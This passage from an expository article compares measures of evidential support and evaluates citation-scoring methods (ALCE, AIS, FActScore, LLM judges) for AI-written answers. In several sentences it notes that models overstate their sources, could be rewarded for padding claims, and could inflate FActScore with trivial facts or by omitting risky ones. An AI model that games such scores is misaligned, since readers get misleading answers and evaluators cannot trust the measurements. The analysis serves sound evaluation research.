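Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, extend the problem to claims that the evidence counts against, and find the result more troubling. Suppose the model cites the museum's website, which lists Monday opening hours, and this lowers the probability that the museum is closed on Mondays from 0.5 to 0.1. If the model adds to its claim that the director is left-handed, the probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01. D goes from −0.4 to −0.04 and LR from 0.11 to 0.19, so on both measures the evidence counts less strongly against the padded claim. Z remains at −0.8, because Z equals R − 1 when a source lowers a claim's probability, and padding leaves R unchanged. Training a model with penalties based on D or LR would therefore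 reward it for adding irrelevant details to claims that its sources contradict.

### The dispute over the likelihood ratio

The philosopher José Zalabardo argued in 2009 that LR is the right measure, by eliminating its rivals one at a time. To eliminate D, he borrowed two cases from George Schlesinger. In one, engineers find a flaw in a type of aircraft, and the probability of a crash on a single flight rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the other, soldiers about to land gliders behind enemy lines learn that bad weather has raised their risk of dying from 26 to 27 percent. Schlesinger thought the aircraft inspection obviously gave much stronger support for a crash than the weather gave for a death. D is almost exactly 0.01 in both cases, whereas R is 10 million for the aircraft and 1.04 for the gliders, and LR is about the same as R.

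The case against R starts with two symptoms of asthma. Most people with asthma wheeze and most have a dry cough, but a dry cough is much more common than wheezing among people without asthma, so wheezing is better evidence of asthma. R and LR both give this result. Zalabardo then extended the principle to comparisons between diseases. If wheezing is as common among people with asthma as weight loss is among people with lung cancer, but wheezing is rarer among people without asthma than weight loss is among people without lung cancer, then wheezing should support asthma more than weight loss supports lung cancer. LR always gives this result, but R sometimes doesn't.

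Glass and McCartney accept the conclusion but think this extension conflicts with the aircraft example. They describe one hypothesis that rises from 2/3 to 76/77 and another that rises from 1/10 to 19/25. The evidence has probability 19/20 under each hypothesis, but the false-alarm rates are 1/40 for the first and 1/30 for the second. LR is therefore higher for the first hypothesis (38 against 28.5), while R is higher for the second (7.6 against 1.48). Anyone who was impressed by the huge relative increase in the aircraft case should therefore rank the second hypothesis higher, which contradicts LR.

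They replace Zalabardo's principle with a weaker one that keeps the evidence fixed. If a source is equally probable under two claims, but less probable if claim A is false than if claim B is false, it should support A more. This rules out R, which depends only on P(e|h) and P(e). They also use the principle against Z, which violates it when the source counts against both claims. Z also does badly on Schlesinger's cases, scoring 0.010 for the aircraft and 0.014 for the gliders.

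The objection to Z based on this principle is weaker than it looks, because the principle also applies to the museum's website. The website is equally probable under the plain claim and the padded one, but less probable if the padded claim is false than if the plain claim is false. The principle therefore implies that the website contradicts the padded claim less, which is the result Crupi and Tentori find troubling. Z gives the two claims the same score, which Glass and McCartney consider a flaw and Crupi and Tentori consider a strength. Crupi and Tentori's view is more suitable for citations, since nobody would want an irrelevant detail to soften a contradiction.

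Roche has replied to both defences of LR. In reply to Zalabardo, Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination* compares the aircraft with a soldier whose chance of dying on a mission rises from 1 to 99 percent. The evidence about the soldier seems much stronger, and D scores it higher (0.98, against 0.01 for the aircraft). R and LR both score the aircraft far higher, with an LR of about 10 million against 9,801 for the soldier. In another of Roche's cases, one claim rises from 0.99 to almost 1 with an LR of 200,000, and another rises from about 0.05 to almost 1 with an LR of 100,000. If support means an increase in probability, it is odd that the claim that barely moved should have twice the score.

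Roche still sees a use for LR. It measures how close a test comes to being positive for everyone with the disease and for nobody else, which Roche calls partial discrimination. If two tests both catch every case, one that gives false alarms for 1 healthy person in 20 is better than one that gives them for 1 in 10, however rare the diseases are. For a citation, LR measures how well a page of this kind separates a true claim from a false one, and a reader with a different prior can still use it.

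Roche's *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* argues against Glass and McCartney, starting with a technical flaw. If the source would be impossible under both claims, LR is 0 for both, so LR also breaks their principle. Requiring the source to be possible fixes this. Roche then distinguishes four meanings of "increase in probability". The increase can be measured from the prior or from the probability that the claim would have without the evidence, and it can be absolute or relative to the largest increase possible. LR fails on all four. For example, LR is 9,801 for a claim that rises from 0.01 to 0.99, but about 23,600 for a claim that rises from 0.0000004 to 0.01 and so is still 99 percent likely to be false. Z, which measures the relative increase from the prior, is 0.99 for the first claim and 0.01 for the second.

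An evaluator who ranks the sentences in an answer by likelihood ratio (LR) could easily run into this problem. The top-ranked sentence might be a claim so improbable to begin with that it remains very improbable even after a good source supports it. If readers are going to take the sentence as true, the evaluator also needs the posterior probability.

### Support for one claim over another

Some philosophers and statisticians, known as likelihoodists, doubt that evidence supports a single hypothesis by any amount at all. Richard Royall and Elliott Sober are the usual references. On their view, evidence supports one specific hypothesis over another, and the strength of that support is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

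P(e|h1) / P(e|h2)

This differs from LR, which compares h with its negation. The negation of "the museum opened in 1986" covers every other year, so P(e|¬h) is an average over those years, weighted by how probable each one was beforehand. Likelihoodists want to keep prior opinions out of the measurement of evidence, and comparing 1986 directly with 1987 does this. The Wikipedia article from the first section, which gave both years for the Bob Marley Museum, presumably favours neither over the other, but it favours both over 1975.

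The ratio measure R, defined as P(e|h) / P(e), fits this view well. Dividing one hypothesis's R by another's cancels P(e) and leaves the likelihoodist's ratio. *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle* (Steel, 2007) examines the principle that evidence supports two hypotheses equally if it is equally probable under both. Of D, R and LR, only R satisfies it. The argument for the principle is that any remaining difference between the hypotheses must come from their priors rather than from this evidence.

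Padding looks less paradoxical from this point of view. The guidebook gives no reason to prefer "closes on Mondays" to "closes on Mondays and has a left-handed director", since it would read the same either way. The padded claim is worse because it was less probable to begin with. A likelihoodist can accept all this and still object to the citation, but only on grounds other than the strength of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports "some consensus" that the objections to R as a measure of support for a single claim are compelling.

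Likelihoodist comparisons are useful when an answer has an obvious rival, such as another date or person. Many cited sentences have no obvious rival, so an evaluator would have to invent one, and the result would depend on which one they chose. For example, a page that mentions "the late 1980s" favours 1986 over 1975 but not over 1987.

### Whether there is one right measure

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditions that each single out one family of measures, given basic assumptions that all the families share. D is the only family in which widening a claim to "h or g", where h and g can't both be true, raises its support exactly when the evidence supports g. R is the only one that always ranks support for different claims by their likelihoods, meaning how probable each claim makes the evidence. LR is the only one in which a source adds the same support whether or not the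 reader has already seen another, independent source. Z is the only one with the two features that Crupi and colleagues take from logic, about how entailment and refutation behave when evidence and claim swap places. Each condition sounds reasonable, but no measure can meet them all.

Small changes to the conditions can also change which measure satisfies them. Peter Milne showed in 1996 that log R is the only function that satisfies five constraints, and called it "the one true measure of confirmation". Huber (2008), in *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure*, altered the argument slightly and got log LR. *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* (2022) derives log LR from a different requirement, that the differences between scores be meaningful and not only their order. Anyone who averages scores over a whole answer relies on the measure meeting that requirement.

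Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, suspects that the ordinary idea of support is too indefinite to settle the matter, and compares it with financial support for a political candidate. One could measure a group's support by the dollars it gave, by its share of the candidate's funds, or by how badly the candidate would have managed without it. A large donation to a rich campaign is a lot of support by the first measure but little by the other two. How much the group supported the candidate therefore has no single answer until someone specifies the measure, and the same may be true of evidence.

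Steel takes a middle position, restricted pluralism, on which several measures are acceptable for different purposes but some are acceptable for none. The measures Steel rejects include S and Nozick's measure, which can give different scores to two sources that leave the same claim equally probable. No single measure makes all the important arguments in Bayesian confirmation theory valid, which is another reason to doubt that one measure will serve every purpose (Broessel 2013, *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux*).

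For citations, the objection to R matters most in practice, because models overstate their sources and add details the sources lack. D handles both faults but gives low scores to good sources for familiar facts. LR and Z handle both faults without that problem, and the choice between them depends on whether an evaluator wants to know how well the source distinguishes a true conclusion from a false one or how much of the reader's doubt it removes.

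### How people judge support

These arguments rely on philosophers' reactions to examples, and other people might react differently. In 2007 Katya Tentori and colleagues published an experiment in which 26 people judged the strength of evidence whose probabilities could be calculated exactly. The experimenters secretly picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. Each participant saw ten balls drawn without replacement, and after every draw judged how much the new ball affected the hypothesis that the urn was A and the hypothesis that it was B.

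A first black ball doubles the odds of urn A, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.67. If the next two balls are also black, the probability reaches 0.90, and a fourth black ball raises it to 0.95. D falls from 0.17 for the first ball to 0.05 for the fourth, because the probability has little room left to rise. Z rises from 0.33 to 0.53, and Kemeny and Oppenheim's version of LR rises from 0.33 to 0.38. Someone who feels that the fourth black ball supports urn A at least as strongly as the first will disagree with D.

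Tentori and colleagues found that the LR family matched people's judgements better than several competitors, including D. Crupi and colleagues then tested Z and the rest of their list on the same data. For each measure, they correlated each participant's ten judgements with the measure's predicted values, then averaged the correlations over the 26 participants. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match.

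| Measure | Urn A | Urn B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| LR (Kemeny and Oppenheim's version) | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Nozick's measure | 0.730 | 0.745 |
| Mortimer's measure | 0.628 | 0.588 |
| R | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| S | 0.594 | 0.613 |
| Carnap's other measure | 0.586 | 0.605 |
| D | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Rips's measure | 0.549 | 0.631 |
| Posterior probability | 0.488 | 0.508 |

The posterior predicted judgments worst, so these participants distinguished the impact of a ball from the probability of the urn. The evidence that Z predicts better than LR is much weaker. Z predicted better for 18 of the 26 people on each hypothesis, but the difference in average correlation was not statistically significant for urn A and was borderline for urn B. Nozick's measure did almost as well as LR, although it fails the simple requirement that a higher posterior for the same claim should mean more support.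 The reanalysis used the data from the original experiment, so it is not a replication.

Crupi and colleagues call for more research outside the urn setting. They mention a 1990 study by Daniel Osherson and colleagues that used verbal arguments about animals, with statements such as "robins use serotonin as a neurotransmitter". People did not generally judge such an argument to be as strong when the premise and conclusion changed places. This result counts against R but does not help to choose between D, LR and Z.

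The urn results are only a limited guide to how people judge cited text. The participants knew what each urn contained and could see the colour of every ball. A person reading a cited web page has to work out what the passage means, decide how far to trust its author, and guess how likely such a page would be if the claim were false. Two careful readers can differ on all of these, and nobody can calculate the correct amount of support to check their answers against.

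## How entailment-based citation scores work

Checking citations by hand is slow, so most evaluators use entailment scores, which come from an older task called textual entailment.

### Entailment as a rise in probability

Glickman and Dagan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment*, consider a program that has to answer the question "Does John speak French?" A text that describes John as a fluent French speaker settles the matter. A text that gives John's birthplace as France leaves some doubt, but makes the answer "yes" much more likely. To cover both texts, they define entailment through probability. A text t entails a hypothesis h if

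P(h|t) > P(h)

This is the condition for positive support in the previous two sections. Glickman and Dagan point out that it is equivalent to requiring log R, the pointwise mutual information of h and t, to be positive. For texts that meet this condition, they use the posterior P(h|t) as the confidence score. If learning the birthplace raises the probability that John speaks French from 0.05 to 0.9, the text entails the answer with confidence 0.9. They add that most applications would need high confidence, and they do not address texts that count against h.

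In this model, t is the event that someone writes the text, not that the text is true. Most people whose father was born in Italy were born there too, but Glickman and Dagan expect that the sentence "His father was born in Italy" would not entail that the son was, because most people about whom somebody reports this were born elsewhere. The example fits their formula badly, because the sentence still raises the probability that the son was born in Italy. Even if only a third of these people were born there, that is far more than the share of all people who were. The sentence fails to entail the son's birthplace only if entailment also requires a high posterior probability.

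### From probabilities to three labels

In practice, annotators recorded only the posterior. Glickman and Dagan told their judges to mark a pair as true if they could infer the hypothesis from the text "with high confidence", and as false if the text was unrelated or made them think the hypothesis was false. The first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, a public test for language software, had similar guidelines. Poliak (2020) reports in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that these guidelines required full entailment in principle but also accepted inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)".

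Larger datasets used three labels. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has more than half a million pairs. To create them, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that the caption entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. Neutral covers everything between the other two. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, note that some instructions define neutral as "neither" and others as "might be correct".

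These labels hide large differences in probability. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers how likely a hypothesis was given its caption, for about 61,600 SNLI pairs. For the caption "A man is singing into a microphone," workers gave the neutral hypothesis "A man performs a song" a probability of 95 percent. They gave 0.6 percent to another neutral hypothesis, that the man is singing the national anthem at a crowded stadium. The hypothesis that a boy hitting a ball with a bat is playing in a baseball game is labeled "entailed," but workers gave it only 78 percent. All these figures are posterior probabilities. The workers did not estimate how likely each hypothesis was without its caption, so the data can't be used to measure how much the caption raised that probability.

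### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) turns entailment into a standard for text that language models write. Under this standard, a statement s is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source.

The test needs a complete statement, so raters have to work out what a sentence means in context. If a user asks how old George Harrison was when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the statement to test is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. Raters then work in two stages:

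1. They see the reply and the conversation before it, but not the source, and judge whether they understand all the information in the reply. Hiding the source stops them from using it to make sense of a vague reply.
2. If they understand the reply, they see the source and judge whether it fully supports all of that information.

A Wikipedia paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date passes, although the reader has to do some arithmetic.

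The standard is strict about details. In one training example, the system answers that the New York subway opened in late 1904, but the source gives only the year. Raters should mark this answer as not fully attributable, even though the subway did open in October 1904. Raters should also ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to a separate evaluation. Thomas Germain's blog post about the hot-dog championship would therefore be acceptable as a source.

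*RARR* (2022) describes an automatic version, auto-AIS. Software splits the text into sentences, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and passes it to an entailment classifier along with the evidence. The classifier outputs "1" if the evidence entails the sentence and "0" if it doesn't, and the score is the probability of a "1". The classifier comes from the same team as *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of methods for checking generated text against a source. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran et al., 2022) uses the 1 or 0 directly and reports the share of answers that get a 1.

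An auto-AIS score is the probability a classifier assigns to a label, not the probability that the claim is true given the source. The classifier was trained on labels from people who sometimes disagree. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) finds that annotators may disagree because they all think a hypothesis is fairly likely but not certain, or because they interpret the text differently. A score of 0.7 could reflect either kind of disagreement.

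### Citation recall and precision

A sentence in an answer often has several citations. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores such answers with *TRUE*, a classifier trained on SNLI and five other datasets. The classifier's output, written φ(passages, s), is 1 if the passages entail the sentence s and 0 otherwise.

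Citation recall measures whether citations fully support the sentences in an answer. A sentence s scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(its cited passages joined together, s) = 1, meaning the entailment model judges that the passages support s. Otherwise it scores 0. An answer's recall is the average score of its sentences.

Citation precision measures whether each citation has a purpose. A citation gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A cited passage c is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

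- φ(c, s) = 0, so the passage does not entail the sentence by itself.
- φ(the other cited passages joined together, s) = 1, so the sentence has full support without it.

If two pages each fully support the sentence, both citations get a score of 1. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this because people often cite more than one source for an important claim, such as medical advice.

Neither score measures whether the answer is correct or complete. As a check, Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. Recall and precision were both 98.7 percent, but the answers contained only 18.9 percent of the correct facts on the benchmark's list, compared with 40.4 percent for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore scores correctness separately.

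### Two lakes

Joining the passages matters when a claim needs more than one source. Suppose a model writes that Lake Arn is deeper than Lake Bell (both invented) and cites two pages. Page 1 gives Lake Arn's depth as 140 metres, and page 2 gives Lake Bell's as 120 metres.

The two pages together entail the claim, so recall is 1. Precision is also 1, because neither page is irrelevant. Neither entails the claim alone, but removing either one would leave the claim unsupported. An evaluator who checked each citation separately would have rejected both.

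Incremental measures assess each page differently. Suppose a reader trusts both pages and initially considered every depth up to 200 metres equally likely for each lake.

| Pages read | Probability of the claim | Difference (D) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | | |
| Page 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Page 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Page 1 supports the claim, because Lake Bell has a 70 percent chance of being shallower than 140 metres. Page 2 alone counts against the claim, because Lake Arn has only a 40 percent chance of being deeper than 120 metres. But for a reader who has already seen page 1, page 2 raises the claim's probability from 70 to 100 percent. An evaluator who uses an incremental measure must therefore decide whether to treat the other cited pages as background knowledge.

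The rule for irrelevant citations fails if the model also cites page 3, which repeats that Lake Arn is 140 metres deep. Page 1 does not entail the claim by itself, and pages 2 and 3 entail it without page 1, so the rule now treats page 1 as irrelevant. It treats page 3 as irrelevant for the same reason, and precision drops to 1/3. Yet removing both pages would leave only page 2, which counts against the claim. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) points out this flaw and redefines precision to avoid it.

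Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can unfairly reject a citation that supports part of a sentence. Their human raters could choose "partially supports", and such a citation counted as precise if the sentence had full support overall. By that standard, all three pages in the lakes example would presumably pass. Page 2 supports the claim in the sense that it provides a premise the claim needs, but on its own it lowers the claim's probability. "Partial support" therefore cannot simply mean a small rise in probability.

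### Later versions

ALCE is still a common starting point. Schreieder and colleagues surveyed research up to February 2025 and found 300 different metrics, but only two evaluation frameworks, ALCE and G-Eval, that more than one study used. In G-Eval, a language model grades the text.

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) reports the harmonic mean of ALCE's citation recall and precision, called citation F1. For a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4, citation F1 is about 0.53.

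*ALiiCE* (2024) splits sentences into smaller claims and checks each one, because ALCE can reject a source that supports one part of a sentence if another source supports the whole sentence. It also notes that several joined passages can be too long for the classifier, which may then miss some of the evidence. According to *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), AttrScore, a language model trained for this task, labels claims that go beyond the source separately from claims that contradict it. Many evaluators now give a general language model written instructions for judging support, as Onweller and colleagues did for the research reports in the first section.

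### Splitting an answer into small claims

Splitting also helps with padded claims, such as the previous section's sentence about the museum's closing day and its left-handed director. The guidebook supports only the closing day, so citation recall for the whole sentence is 0, the same as if the guidebook covered neither fact. If the evaluator splits the sentence first, only the claim about the director fails.

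*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures the share of a text's facts that a knowledge source supports. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and a person or a program checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. Biographies by ChatGPT scored 58 percent. About 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single label per sentence would have hidden. The evaluator chooses the knowledge source for FActScore, but the same method works with the pages that a model cites.

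The score assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, lists the same assumptions. Equal weights make the score easy to inflate. An answer with one supported fact and one false one scores 50 percent, and adding eight trivial facts from the source raises it to 90 percent without correcting the error. The score also does not penalize omissions, so a model can raise its score by leaving out facts it is likely to get wrong.

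Small claims can lose the context they depend on. If a biography invents a marriage, nobody can check the next claim, that the couple had two children. Min and colleagues' raters labelled such claims "irrelevant", and these lowered the score just as unsupported claims did.

The splitter can also drop qualifications. If it turns "the museum probably closes on Mondays" into "the museum closes on Mondays", the evaluator tests a stronger claim than the one in the answer. A source that says "usually closed on Mondays" might support the original sentence but not the new one.

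The links between claims are harder to preserve when an answer is split up. "The ferry stopped because its engine failed" contains two facts, and a page could support both but give the weather as the reason the ferry stopped. Rashkin and colleagues had raters judge whole summaries for a similar reason, since statements that each match the source can misrepresent it in combination, for example by putting events in the wrong order. Even when the claims are independent, a high average score can overstate how likely the whole answer is to be correct. If each of ten such claims has a posterior probability of 0.95, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 percent.

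The score also depends on how finely the software splits the text. A sentence with three supported facts and one unsupported fact scores 0 if it is judged as a whole, but 75 percent if each fact is judged separately. *RARR* uses whole sentences because linguists have no agreed definition of a claim.

### What an entailment label measures

An ideal entailment label marks proof, which raises the posterior to 1 and gets the highest possible LR and Z.

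In practice, entailment requires slightly less than certainty, but the passage itself should still be enough to convince a reader who doubted the claim. Raising a reader's belief in the claim from 1 percent to 99 percent requires a likelihood ratio of 9,801. A reader who starts at 95 percent needs a ratio of only about 5 to reach 99 percent, and stays at 95 percent after reading an irrelevant passage.

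A judge that draws on its own knowledge can easily confuse these cases. If it rates how probable the claim is given the passage, its rating is a posterior, which also reflects its prior beliefs. The table below applies three tests to the five example pairs, assuming that the anonymous post and the guidebook state the claims in question.

| Claim | Prior | Posterior | Content establishes the claim | Posterior is at least 0.9 | Posterior is above the prior |
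|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Canberra is the capital | 0.98 | 0.999 | yes | yes | yes |
| B: The mayor resigned | 0.001 | 0.02 | yes | no | yes |
| C: The museum closes on Mondays | 0.5 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| D: Aspirin can irritate the stomach | 0.95 | 0.95 | no | yes | no |
| E: The ferry runs every day | 0.99 | 0.95 | no | yes | no |

A judge that scores claims by their probability given the source accepts the aspirin claim, whose source is irrelevant, and the ferry claim, whose source counts against it. Glickman and Dagan's definition, with their requirement of high confidence, rejects both because neither source makes its claim more likely. It also rejects the claim that the mayor resigned, because that claim's probability given the source is too low. The entailment test accepts the resignation claim because the test is applied as if the anonymous post were true.

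The "according to" test is meant to keep the judge's own beliefs out. A judge should reject "according to this article, aspirin can irritate the stomach" if the article covers only who invented aspirin. But the judge still needs some background knowledge. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy. Glickman and Dagan also saw no clear border between knowing what words mean and knowing that people who live in Paris live in France.

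As a workable rule, the judge may use background knowledge to connect the passage to the claim, but that knowledge should not make the claim probable by itself. The judge can rely on knowing which films belong to the trilogy, since the trilogy's length can't be inferred from that alone. But a judge who already knows that aspirin irritates the stomach could accept the claim without reading the article.

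Classifiers can also produce a score from the claim alone. Chen and colleagues trained one model on SNLI hypotheses without their captions, and its predictions still had a correlation of 0.41 with people's probability estimates. With the captions, the correlation was 0.63. They attribute the caption-free result to a hidden bias in the hypotheses. If a score barely changes when the passage is missing, it is weak evidence that the passage supports the claim.

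### Strong evidence that falls short of proof

Suppose a model writes that a drug lowers blood pressure and cites a trial with a positive result. If such a trial has an 80 percent chance of a positive result when the drug works and a 5 percent chance when it does not, the likelihood ratio (LR) is 16. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the drug works should now be about 94 percent confident. But the result could still be a false alarm, so on a strict reading the passage does not entail the claim. The passage is therefore labeled "not supported", the same label given to an article with an LR of 1, such as one about who invented aspirin.

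Testimony that a suspect left a building just after a theft may greatly increase the probability that the suspect is guilty, but it doesn't entail guilt, because an innocent person could have left at the same moment. Entailment labels have a single cut-off close to certainty, and all evidence below it is scored the same. ALCE's φ is 0 both for testimony like this and for a page that refutes the claim.

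A separate label for contradictions identifies the refutation, but the trial and the irrelevant article would still both be labeled neutral. Nighojkar and colleagues argue that neutral already combines texts that give no strong reason either way with texts that give strong reasons for both sides. The Wikipedia article with two founding dates for the Bob Marley Museum belongs to the second group. They also object to treating neutral as the midpoint of a probability scale, because a posterior of 0.5 could come from evidence that cancels out or from no evidence at all.

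A model can avoid the "not supported" label by reporting what the source found. The trial entails "in one trial, patients who took the drug had lower blood pressure", and the witness's statement entails "a witness saw the suspect leave the building". These sentences are more accurate, but the reader still has to work out how far they support the conclusion. If the software that splits the answer drops "in one trial", the citation is labeled "not supported" again.

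## How well citation scores agree with human readers

Some citation scores match human labels very well on one set of answers and hardly at all on another. Human readers also disagree with each other, and their labels sometimes depend on more than whether the passage establishes the claim.

### A test of eight scorers

In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein of Amazon Web Services tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 human-labelled pairs of sentences and evidence from AttributionBench. This benchmark combines four datasets of cited answers.

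Five of the scorers measure similarity between the claim and the passage. Lexical overlap divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in both combined. MiniLM and MPNet each turn the two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compare the lists. Another scorer blends MiniLM with lexical overlap. BERTScore matches each word to the most similar word in the other text, taking context into account.

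The remaining three are classifiers. One was trained to recognize entailment on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, and another on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The third, MiniCheck, was built to check claims against documents. The table gives each scorer's AUROC and the results for the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which judged a smaller sample.

| Scorer | AttributedQA | LFQA | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
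|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 0.634 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.539 |
| MiniLM | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.800 | 0.608 |
| MPNet | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.779 | 0.618 |
| Blend | 0.807 | 0.764 | 0.828 | 0.603 |
| BERTScore | 0.692 | 0.909 | 0.838 | 0.569 |
| MNLI classifier | 0.904 | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.565 |
| FEVER classifier | 0.897 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.608 |
| MiniCheck | 0.884 | 0.852 | 0.783 | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (sample) | 0.918 | 0.878 | 0.794 | 0.731 |

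Of the eight scorers, the MNLI classifier does best on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but it is barely better than guessing on the long answers in LFQA. BERTScore does best on LFQA and is second to last on AttributedQA. The scorers' rankings on the two datasets have a Kendall correlation of −0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

Ding and colleagues leave open why the MNLI classifier failed. One possible reason is long evidence, which averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA. A classifier trained on single sentences may have trouble combining facts from many. But doubling the amount of text it could process did not help (0.527), and among passages of similar length, it scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Long answers alone can't be the reason either, because the same classifier came first, with 0.800, on HAGRID, a separate set of long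 answers that cite short quotations.

An evaluator who has no human labels for their own system's answers might choose the scorer with the best average on other people's datasets. Ding and colleagues simulated this by hiding one of four datasets at a time. With LFQA hidden, the MNLI classifier has the best average on the other three, but it scores near chance on LFQA. With AttributedQA hidden, the evaluator picks BERTScore, which scores 0.692 on that dataset when the best scorer gets 0.904. Across the four datasets, the chosen scorer falls an average of 0.172 below the best one. Always using MiniCheck reduces that gap to 0.044, but the evaluator would have chosen MiniCheck in only two of the four cases.

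The instability also appears outside AttributionBench. Across eight other datasets with 7,336 pairs, four different scorers came first depending on the dataset, and the MNLI classifier ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. Ding and colleagues compared scores for individual pairs, so they did not study whether a badly chosen scorer would also put whole AI systems in the wrong order. Their labelled data is all in English.

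### Language models as judges

Claude Opus 4.8 stayed well above chance in the Amazon test and did much better than any other scorer on ExpertQA. It was worse than BERTScore on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, and it cost about 100 times as much as the automatic scorers. It also returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 sampled pairs. Counting each of those as 0.5 lowers its AUROC on AttributedQA from 0.918 to 0.892, just below the MNLI classifier's.

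In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 pairs from the benchmark. Ding and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the human labels. On Stanford-GenSearch, the models had a kappa of 0.90 with each other and still disagreed with the human labels. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that their verdicts are right.

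*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison between human judges and GPT-4o, by now an old model. It used 45 submissions to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests organised by the US standards agency NIST, which also trained the judges. The judges labelled almost 11,000 pairs of sentences and passages as full, partial or no support.

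For 22 of the 36 questions, the judges labeled the pairs from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's for 56 percent of pairs. Given how often the judges and GPT-4o used each label, about 34 percent would have matched by chance, so kappa is about 0.33. GPT-4o chose "no support" for 18 percent of pairs, while the judges chose it for 35 percent.

For the other 14 questions, the judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the share of matches rose to 72 percent. This figure does not measure independent agreement, because seeing the label may have helped the judges notice things they would have missed, but may also have made them accept doubtful labels.

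GPT-4o did better at ranking systems. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 submissions by average support, the human and GPT-4o rankings had a Kendall correlation above 0.79. Errors on individual sentences partly cancel out in an average, so a judge can compare systems well and still be unreliable on individual citations.

### How often people disagree

Thakur and colleagues had another person label from scratch 537 pairs on which the NIST judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. When the NIST judge had not seen GPT-4o's label, the new reader agreed with the judge 31 percent of the time and with GPT-4o 51 percent of the time. When the judge had seen it, the figures were similar, at 37 and 52 percent.

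The NIST judges and GPT-4o had already disagreed on all the rechecked pairs, so these figures overstate how often two people would disagree in general, but they do imply a rough minimum. The NIST judges and GPT-4o disagreed on 44 percent of the pairs judged from scratch, and the new reader contradicted the NIST judge on 69 percent of the rechecked pairs. Even if the new reader had agreed with the NIST judge on everything else, the two people would have given different labels to about 30 percent of all pairs.

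Some of the human errors came from careless reading. One passage said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, but the judge marked a sentence saying the same thing as having no support. Another judge gave full support to the sentence that Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup with Conor Kennedy, though the passage did not say so. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they remembered about the topic. GPT-4o also made errors, such as treating security specialists as police and overlooking the ends of long sentences.

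*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of the task, with 105 research requests of several sentences each. The track received over 150 submissions. Assessors again compare each sentence with its cited document.

Human disagreement limits how closely a model judge can match human labels, as a related TREC task on report writing shows. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that the organisers used GPT-5 Mini to fill in 7,961 missing support labels. On 1,000 pairs that people had already labelled, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. When the organisers checked a small sample of the human labels, their judgements matched those labels about as often.

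### What readers want from a citation

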